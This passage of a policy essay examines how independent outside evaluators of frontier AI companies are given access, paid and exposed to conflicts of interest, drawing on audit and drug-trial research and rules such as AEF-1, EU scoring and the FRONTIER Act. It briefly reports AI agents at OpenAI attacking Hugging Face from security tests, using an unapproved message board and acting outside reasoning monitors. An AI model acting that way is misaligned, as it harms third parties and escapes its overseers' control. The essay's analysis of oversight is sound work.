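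The pilots are still a large improvement on earlier work. Apollo Research's six people over four months is 24 person-months of work, compared with the three weeks METR spent on its pilot at Anthropic. METR will also set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected.

The restricted scope matters most for faults that nobody expects. The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the security tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. An evaluator limited to checking the accuracy of those monitors could have done so very well without ever looking at the tests where the attack began. Transluce can ask for more access and plans to report which requests OpenAI refused. This will reveal some gaps, but Transluce cannot request access to something it does not know exists.

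Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like a contractor's, since its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. The work may do little to reassure the public, but it could help OpenAI find faults, perhaps more than a formal assessment with narrower access would.

### Secrets, security and usable evidence

Companies have serious reasons to restrict access. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. A skilled evaluator can use a model's word probabilities, for example, to work out its size and parts of its design. Evaluators may also unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to consider this risk because METR now works with both.

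Working on site can reduce the security risk. Remote access means sending credentials over the internet to an organisation whose security may be weak, while an embedded evaluator can use a company laptop in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues argue in their September paper that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

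Legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to produce a report by its security consultant. An AI company that shares incident records with an evaluator could face a similar order, while a competitor that refuses all evaluators avoids the risk. This risk is a reason to require every company to take part, but it doesn't make deep access less useful for finding faults.

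Access can also produce little of value. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the companies' new commitments produce useful results. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is particularly weak on repeatability because nobody outside the company can rerun a test that depends on its private systems.

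An evaluator with more access may still fail to trigger a fault. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW, says a major risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that evaluators never try. His comments appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators organise their work around trying to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. If a company claims that its monitors cover all internal agents, the evaluator can work out what would disprove the claim, such as an agent whose activity never reaches the monitors, and ask for the records and systems it needs to look for one. If the company refuses, the claim remains unverified. But a company may make no claim about a danger it has overlooked, so evaluators also need some time to investigate without a specific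 claim to test.

### Whether embedded evaluators come to think like their hosts

An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for months may begin to find the same things normal as they do. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using an unapproved message board and saw no need to stop the test. An evaluator who had heard every week that agents do odd things in tests might have agreed with them. The evaluator's judgment could have changed this way without any threats or bribes, and the evaluator might not have noticed.

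The opening illustration understates this danger. The embedded evaluator there dismissed a quarter of the faults it saw and still came out well ahead. But an embedded evaluator is likely to dismiss the same faults as the company's staff. If that quarter included every fault the staff had overlooked, the evaluator would add nothing to the company's own testing, however many faults it reported.

Banks and nuclear plants have hosted resident inspectors for years, and Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. In the United States, a federal regulator permanently keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant. According to 凤凰网, the banking-law scholar Julie Andersen Hill says that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them afterwards of being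 too close to the banks.

Such accusations are weak evidence that closeness caused the failures. Critics making them after a failure know which warnings mattered, and a more distant examiner might have overlooked the same warnings or never seen them. Regulators do take the risk seriously, and rules in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing provide for rotating inspectors or making them wait before joining a company they inspected. Waiting periods, though, mainly address the temptation of a future job. We can't tell from the accusations or the rules how many faults inspectors miss because they have grown used to a place.

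Bank examiners also have much more power than embedded AI evaluators. Hill notes that examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or, in extreme cases, close it. Embedded AI evaluators can only investigate and report. If a company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, she says, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. An evaluator who must persuade the company's staff to act also has a reason to adopt their way of describing a problem.

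An evaluator that works outside a company's offices may still share its outlook. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. That goes too far as a claim about finding faults, since one METR employee found holes in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks. But the ties are a good reason not to rely on METR alone, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies in its letter to embed several organisations with different viewpoints.

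Rotating evaluators would help preserve an outsider's perspective, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems again, and a newcomer could easily have missed the labelling flaw at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues suggest that non-embedded members of the evaluation organisation could review the findings periodically. The embedded team could make that review more useful by listing, in its first weeks, everything at the company that seems strange or worrying. Months later, their non-embedded colleagues could go through the list and ask what evidence had resolved each concern.

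## Payment, careers and the wish to be invited back

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to share their outlook, even if they want nothing from the company. But most evaluators want another contract, continued access or something else from the company, and some would like a job there. This can lead them to give a more lenient verdict even if the company never asks them to say anything false.

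A company can influence its evaluator by choosing it, paying for its work, hiring its staff later, and deciding whether to give it access again. Avoiding one of these ties doesn't remove the others. For example, METR takes no money from the leading AI companies, but it still needs their permission to examine their unreleased models.

### How an honest evaluator comes to report less

The pressure works mainly on doubtful findings. Suppose an evaluator notices odd behaviour that is probably, but not certainly, a real fault. Reporting it may raise a false alarm, and any criticism may cost the evaluator some of the company's goodwill. Leaving it out may mean missing a real fault. An evaluator that weighed these costs would report the behaviour only if the probability of a real fault was above a threshold:

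reporting threshold = (cost of a false alarm + cost to the relationship) ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fault)

Suppose a false alarm and a missed fault each do 1 unit of harm. If criticism does no harm to the relationship, the threshold for reporting a finding is a 50% chance that it is real. If criticism does 0.5 units of harm to the relationship, the threshold rises to 75%. An evaluator with ten doubtful findings, each 70% likely to be real, would report all ten in the first case and none in the second. On average, seven real faults would then go unreported, even though the evaluator had written nothing it believed to be false.

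The risk of losing goodwill has less effect on whether evaluators report faults that look serious. If missing a fault does 9 units of harm instead of 1, the same loss of goodwill raises the threshold only from 10% to 15%. The wish to stay on good terms should therefore mostly suppress findings that seem minor, but some of those turn out to matter, as the agents' message board at OpenAI did.

People may not weigh the consequences as deliberately as the formula implies. The psychology paper *Conflict of Interest* (2004) argues that self-interest tends to act automatically and outside awareness, while professional duty more often requires conscious thought. People find it hard to correct for an influence they haven't noticed. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals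 often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

No published experiment appears to have measured either effect in AI evaluators. The best causal evidence comes from pollution audits.

### Factories that paid their own auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors paid so little were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

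Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
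- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories still under the old system, which gave the researchers something close to a gold label for both groups. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the repeat readings showed 59%.

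| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that repeat checks placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% but did not disappear. Auditors under the new system still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the repeat checks found.

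Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that, under the new system, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. So the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. The same firms reported more truthfully when the factory didn't choose or pay them and someone might check their work.

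Factories under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to 0.14. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

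Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The bonus for accuracy may have had an effect of its own, because reported pollution under the new system had been falling but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The researchers treat this as only suggestive because they did not randomise the timing.

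They also argue that each change depends on the others. A factory could bribe an auditor it had not chosen if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor work if assignment were not random. The trial never tested a central fund by itself, which limits its use as evidence for a central fund for AI evaluators.

### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has far more data on paid research, but the evidence is less clean. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from the medical research network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. By the first ratio, if 50 in 100 independent studies found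 that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

Sponsorship of these studies wasn't random, and companies may pay to test products that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. The review also combines studies that companies ran themselves with studies they only funded, so it doesn't isolate the effect of paying an outsider.

Its more useful finding for evaluators is that the usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did no worse on most of them and did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. A study can pass all these checks and still use an easy test, for instance by comparing a new drug with too low a dose of the old one. Similarly, an AI evaluator could run a flawless test for a danger that the developer had already fixed.

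Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. Readers who look only at an evaluator's summary may therefore get a more favorable impression than the data support.

The most relevant comparison for missed failures is how often sponsored and unsponsored studies find a product harmful. Only four papers covered this, and the margin of error runs from far fewer favourable results in sponsored studies to almost three times as many. The review therefore doesn't establish whether sponsorship hides harms.

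### Auditors who believed their own figures

Company money could bias a report by leading evaluators to knowingly misreport what they found, or by distorting their judgment so that they no longer see the truth. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran three experiments to tell these two effects apart in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

In the first study, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the rest read that they worked for an outside investor. Nine later withdrew their answers. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. When the auditors estimated the correct figures themselves, the two groups differed in the same direction, but the difference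 could have been due to chance.

The eight-point gap is modest, but the auditors were under only modest pressure. The client was imaginary, no fee was at stake, and nobody had to defend a decision. The auditors had also signed a form titled "Auditor independence and bias", so most must have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four. One person played the buyer of a company, one the seller, and each had an agent who advised on the company's value. Afterwards the agents gave the researchers a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it came close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set. They no longer had any reason to please their client. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

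The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. On average they thought it had moved their figure by less than $1 million, but their figures were roughly $3 million to $4 million away from the experts'. This is a problem for any policy that relies on evaluators to declare that they were impartial, because a sincere declaration may be wrong.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gain, and some could win future business from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations, but it did affect the advice that clients saw. Agents who hoped for future business simply endorsed the client's valuation 17% of the time, compared with about half in the other two groups. This doesn't show that they were more independent, because two-thirds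 of the changes they suggested pushed the valuation further in the client's favour. Each group had fewer than 20 agents, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that readers should look at the direction of an evaluator's objections as well as their number.

In the third experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their client showed a bias of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Working for one side was enough to bias agents' private valuations.

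These agents had first argued for a client and then tried to be neutral, which is harder than starting neutral. AI evaluators don't normally begin as a company's advocates, so the closer comparison is the first experiment, which had the smallest effect.

Gujarat's auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed, even though the experiments suggest that people cannot correct a bias they don't notice. This is probably because many of the auditors had been making up readings, which people can stop doing when someone checks. Repeat checks should help less against an evaluator who honestly reads an ambiguous transcript in the company's favour, unless the second reader has no tie to the company.

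### What carries over to AI evaluation

Gujarat could impose its new system because audits were mandatory for factories. A factory that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet about 30% submitted none in a typical year. AI companies mostly take part in evaluations voluntarily. If an outside body assigned a company a strict evaluator, the company could decline, so random assignment would need either a law or a promise that companies could not easily drop.

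It would also need more evaluators. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, but only a few organisations can assess the most capable AI models in depth, and they specialise in different dangers. For now, Anthropic picks its own evaluators, though it says they should hold no equity in the company.

Scarcity helps evaluators in one respect, because a company that wants a credible verdict has few evaluators to choose from. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but they add that recent American history shows concentration does not keep reports reliable without oversight.

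Repeat checks would be easier to adopt. A team that never works for the developer could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, or reread a fifth of its transcripts, without telling the evaluator which ones. This would work well for software tasks that a program can score, but less well for judgements about what a model intended, where two careful readers may disagree. If the evidence is in a company's private systems, the second team would also need access, which the company may refuse.

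There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done, so we can't use the 80% fall in false reports to predict what similar reforms would achieve in AI. But an AI evaluator's behaviour probably does depend on who can replace it, as the auditors' behaviour did.

For embedded evaluators, the obvious remedy is a longer guarantee of access. Transluce and Apollo Research have only short pilots at OpenAI, so both will soon depend on the company's goodwill for an extension. If OpenAI guaranteed access for three years, a critical report in the first year would hurt them much less. Duflo and colleagues likewise suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. The drawbacks are that the company may have to keep a poor evaluator, and that the evaluator has longer to get used to the company's way of thinking.

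### METR's account of its own pressures

METR has described these pressures from the inside. The companies that took part in the pilot for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had no right to approve the public version. That was an improvement on earlier agreements, under which METR had to submit some reports for approval. But METR discloses that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this shaped both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way:

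- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
- METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and noted them only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies.

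Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good editing. It becomes a bias only if the evaluator holds flattering claims to a lower standard, and a reader of the finished report can't check whether that happened. The claims METR describes were uncertain and seemed unimportant, so they are the kind that the reporting threshold would remove first.

The option to leave silently could hide more. Suppose five companies join such a pilot and the one with the worst findings drops out. Readers would see a report on the other four and conclude that the industry was safer than it is. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but the agreement would have hidden it if it had. METR offered the option so that companies would take part at all, and a stricter pilot might have had fewer participants and found less.

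The decision not to compare companies also has drawbacks. A customer or regulator who wants to know which company monitors its AI agents worst gets little help, and that company feels less pressure to improve.

METR writes that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations. There is no reason to doubt its sincerity, but Moore and colleagues' agents were presumably sincere too. METR's later conduct is better evidence than its statement, because its autumn reviews sharply criticised Anthropic's August risk report while METR depended on Anthropic for access. So the wish to be invited back does not stop METR from making serious criticisms in public, but we don't know whether it leads METR to drop smaller ones.

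### Shared funders and former colleagues

Some critics think the threat to independence starts well before any particular evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces how money and staff move among AI companies, charities and the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. By this account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Many of the organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations and has long worried about AI.

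Bak-Coleman and others give several examples of such ties:

- The chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later ran the AI programme at a charity linked to effective altruism.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.
- One member of the team for METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, as Bak-Coleman points out from METR's own disclosures.
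- A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quotes METR's reply that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

A possible job at the company is the most worrying of these ties, because it gives an evaluator something to lose during the assessment itself. A past job may leave loyalties behind, but it also teaches people where a company's weak points are. Taking someone who is in job talks off the assessment would do very little harm unless nobody else on the team had the same skills.

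Donors' money influences evaluators less directly. Gyges traces one chain of funding to METR from Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later a programme at the RAND Corporation that granted METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. Even if Gyges is right, for the money to soften a finding, a METR researcher would have to want to please a donor two steps away, who might well prefer a harsh report. Donors who fear catastrophic AI are more likely to influence which dangers evaluators study. Several organisations could all focus on rogue agents and give little attention to bad medical advice.

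The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, an evaluator, reports that employees of Anthropic gave 32% of the organization's revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI another 6%. All of it came as donations without conditions, and Transluce has never carried out a paid evaluation. Neither company can cancel its employees' donations, but Transluce could still lose about a third of its income if it lost the goodwill of Anthropic's staff.

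A financial tie can also make an evaluator too harsh. Transluce now assesses OpenAI and has received about five times as much from the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Goodfire, which also works inside OpenAI, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Neither fact shows that these evaluators favour Anthropic. But if such ties affect their work, they would probably miss more faults at Anthropic and raise more false alarms at OpenAI.

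Defenders of the evaluators reply that little expertise exists outside these circles. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do. One alternative is the contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, but its head of AI complains that many evaluations look only at performance and ignore questions such as how often a model writes insecure code. Excluding everyone with a tie would probably cause evaluators to miss more faults in the near term, which is a good reason to tolerate some ties even though they aren't harmless.

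A second reply is that refusing company money limits direct pressure. METR is funded by donations, so no AI company can threaten to withhold a fee. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which Gyges considers a form of payment because the companies sell that access. This objection is weak when METR is testing a company's own model, since the free use only covers the cost of the test. The objection is stronger when METR uses the free access for its other research and engineering, because it would otherwise have to pay for that use.

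The evaluators' defenders also point out that a tie is not proof of bias. Bak-Coleman largely accepts this, but argues that even if former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds, the problem lies in the structure and in whether the public can trust it. The essay's test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment, which measures credibility rather than how many faults an evaluator finds.

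Duflo and colleagues checked auditors in Gujarat for bias by measuring the same chimneys again, so they did not have to argue about the auditors' connections. To settle the question for AI, a funder could give people with no ties to the industry a sample of an evaluator's raw transcripts, with the company's name removed, and ask them which faults they would report. If the evaluator's published findings regularly left out faults that these readers included, and did so more often for companies with which it had close ties, the critics would have the evidence they now lack. The readers would need enough expertise to recognise the faults, and the companies would have to let them see the transcripts.

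## Rules on who counts as an independent evaluator

Nobody has yet compared an evaluator's published findings with a blind reading of its transcripts, so rule-writers have to decide in advance which ties are acceptable. Some rules ban a tie, which changes who does the evaluation. Others only require the evaluator to disclose it. Disclosure may discourage a few people from forming the tie, but otherwise the same person does the same work, so it mainly helps readers decide how far to trust the result.

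### What evaluators ask of one another

The most detailed rules come from evaluators. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio helped write the standard, so some of its writers also have to meet it.

AEF-1 requires that the provider of the system under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist turns these conditions into questions, such as whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

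Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1. The policy bars anyone from evaluating a developer's systems while working for that developer or holding a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. Transluce may take money from AI developers, even for evaluations, but must disclose it. It also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers' employees, counting only people who worked for a developer when they donated. The figure would therefore leave out a donation from someone who left a developer last month and still holds a large stake in it.

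The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside companies. Its five conditions concern independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies. These restrictions cover the provider's rivals as well, whereas AEF-1's rule on control covers only the provider.

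The table compares these rules with the two tests in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress.

| Rule | Ownership and control | Payment | Current staff | Past jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No control by the provider | Evaluator discloses potential conflicts | Evaluator discloses current jobs at the provider or a direct competitor | No specific question |
| Open letter | No ownership or governance by any frontier AI company | No other significant business, and no reward that depends on findings | Evaluator discloses and mitigates conflicts | No set period |
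| Transluce's policy | Transluce holds no equity in AI developers | Allowed if disclosed | No one with a job or significant financial interest at the developer | No set period |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | No financial interest in either direction | Allowed, but not tied to results | Report lists conflicts of staff | No set period |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Independence from the AI industry | Verifier reports its sources of funding | Verifier audits its own staff and leaders | Left to regulation |

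Most of these rules deal with money and ownership at the time of the evaluation. They would stop a company from paying directly for a favorable verdict, but an evaluator can meet nearly all of them and still have a reason to please the company if it hopes to be invited to do future evaluations.

The letter's condition on retaliation addresses that wish most directly. Its signatories want companies not to file retaliatory lawsuits, and want evaluators to have funding they can expect to keep after unflattering findings. An evaluator with less to lose by criticising a company should be more willing to report faults it is unsure about. But the letter isn't binding and doesn't specify who would provide the funding.

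### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is long but has many gaps. It is about 19 pages long, while the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is roughly one page. About a third of AEF-1's 39 references are self-citations.

The simplest hole is in the question about employment. It asks only about simultaneous jobs, so an evaluator can answer "No" after leaving the company last week, finishing a consulting contract or receiving a job offer. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

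- METR answered "No" for the assessment of Anthropic that it published in November 2026, although one member of the team was in talks with the company about a job.
- Tom Cunningham's earlier employment at OpenAI does not appear in the AEF-1 checklist for METR's Frontier Risk Report.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is a listed contributor to its system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

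None of these cases shows that anybody softened a finding, and Hewitt's and Cunningham's experience may have helped them know what to examine. Bak-Coleman knew about the job talks because METR disclosed them elsewhere in the same assessment. The checklist didn't require that disclosure, so a less scrupulous evaluator could give the same answer and leave such talks out.

A second objection is that AEF-1 doesn't bar control by a competitor. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, as long as the evaluator disclosed any equity stake its controller held. Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic, would have to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but could continue its work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

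This gap probably matters less for missed failures than the gap about jobs does, because an evaluator controlled by a rival has a reason to search hard for failures. The exception is when two companies each control the other's evaluator.

Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. In the essay's hypothetical case, a brother leaves the AI company he founded with his sister and gives her his shares. He then sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. Their father, whom they had asked to invest in the company, funds the evaluator through his charity. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would flag any of these ties.

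AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts might cover a sister's shares, since few people would think them irrelevant. But a general duty works only if the evaluator recognises the conflict, and the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments badly underestimated how much their role had swayed them. A specific question about siblings and parents is easier to answer honestly than a broad one about anything that might matter.

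The remaining objections concern donors, who may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and future access. An evaluator can easily address part of the donor problem by asking large donors what they own and publishing the answers. Disclosure would do little about future access. Nearly every evaluator who works with a company's permission wants to keep that permission, so disclosing this would give readers almost no information.

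Better contracts would do more to protect an evaluator's independence. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators and developers to agree on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict access halfway through or stop an evaluator from following up a worrying finding. They also warn that a developer could undermine the review by controlling the evaluator's notes and records.

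*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies a similar idea to tests that several countries run together. It treats independence as a feature of the whole arrangement, including who defines the harms and the scoring, who controls the computing power and the model, and whether participants can publish, repeat and continue the work. Its conditions include written, multi-year access terms and computing power supplied directly to each participant. Kenya's part in one joint exercise on AI agents was not shown to meet the access condition, because Kenya reached the model through the exercise itself and the public record doesn't show how long its access lasted or whether it could renew it. An evaluator in that position could have no financial tie to any developer and still be unable to check a suspicious result a month later.

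Bak-Coleman posted these objections on 3 December 2026, and the Forum does not appear to have published a reply. People involved in the Forum's work had responded to the first essay by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The open letter offers a partial defence, since its signatories call their conditions incomplete and ask for stronger, enforced standards.

### How far back to look

Scientific journals have long asked authors about past ties. Bak-Coleman cites PNAS, which treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals use, covers 36 months.

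Adding a similar question to AEF-1 would take evaluators a few minutes, but it would cover only the period before the evaluation and miss a job offer that someone hopes to receive. The checklist would need a separate question about job offers and discussions, which matters more because someone who hopes for a job still has something to lose.

These journals use the period to decide what an author must disclose, not who may write. Turning it into a ban would be far more restrictive. Suppose an evaluator has hired former company staff at a steady rate over the past eight years, all straight from their old jobs. A 48-month ban would exclude half of them from assessing their former employers, while a 12-month ban would exclude one in eight. Either ban would exclude the people with the most recent knowledge of how those companies work.

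The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let members of their guideline-writing panels who have a relevant tie to a company join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. They count a tie as relevant if the company makes a product under discussion or a competing one.

An AI evaluator could divide its work in the same way. A former OpenAI employee could design tests of OpenAI's models and search the transcripts, the tasks where inside knowledge helps most. Colleagues without such ties would then decide which doubtful findings to report. The former employee could still steer the search away from some problems, but the team would keep their expertise.

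### The European Union's scores

The EU has begun to make evaluators' independence something officials can grade. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes outside evaluators in this process.

The AI Office, which checks compliance, is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports positive feedback as well as questions and concerns, some about how to score financial and management independence. The system is not final, and the AI Office says its views may change.

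Under the proposed test, evaluators should be "free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence". Operational influence is a useful addition because a company can shape an evaluation by controlling its tools and timetable without owning or paying the evaluator. But like AEF-1's rule on control, the test covers only the provider and not rivals or donors.

If the AI Office added the marks for expertise and independence, each out of five, an evaluator with 5 for expertise and 1 for independence would tie with one that had 3 for each. An expert who depends on the company might find many faults but report few of them. A minimum mark on each scale would stop high expertise from making up for low independence, though a high minimum could leave very few evaluators.

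The EU's code, as published in July 2025, lets a company go without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones. A demanding standard could make qualified evaluators scarce and so lead to fewer outside evaluations, unless the AI Office also checks how hard the company looked.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main U.S. federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

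The bill has two tests of independence, which depend on the size of the developer. Every large developer would need a yearly third-party audit. It could not hire an auditor if "either the developer or the third party has a financial interest" in the other, and it could not tie payment to the results. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published safety framework, so even an independent audit would not cover a danger that the company had left out of the framework.

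The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself was adequate. To get a licence, the verifier would have to show the Commerce Department "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

That test is much broader than AEF-1's because it covers the whole industry. Officials could use it to exclude an evaluator controlled by a rival, or one whose donors own shares in AI companies. Read strictly, it could also exclude Transluce, which got 38% of its 2025 revenue from the staff of two AI companies, and perhaps METR, whose team includes former company staff. Elsewhere the bill refers to "adequate" independence, which gives officials wide discretion, and it leaves the detailed rules on conflicts to regulation.

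Under the bill's most promising rule, a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved fail to meet the bill's standard for catastrophic risk. It can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out.

The threat to its licence would give a verifier more to lose by missing a fault. In the last section's example, the risk of losing 0.5 units of goodwill raised the evaluator's reporting threshold from 50% to 75%. If the threat doubled the loss from a missed fault to 2 units, the threshold would fall back to (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 2), or 50%. This would happen only for faults that the verifier expected someone to discover later.

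The bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in the Gujarat trial. These checks would work best if they were random and done by a different verifier, but the bill requires neither. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Small non-profits might be unable to do the work without that protection, but it gives verifiers one less reason to be careful.

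The developer would still choose its verifier, so it could look for the most lenient organisation that meets the licence's minimum standard. The bill would require a federal watchdog to report every year on how independent verifiers are from the industry, which could reveal the problem but not correct it.

The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and it must do so by helping to make weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A medical model that failed to send patients to hospital would almost certainly fall outside this definition. A narrow scope can limit a law's effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology writes that the scope of New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software appears to have been too narrow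 to change employers' behaviour much.

### Accreditation, funding and levels of audit

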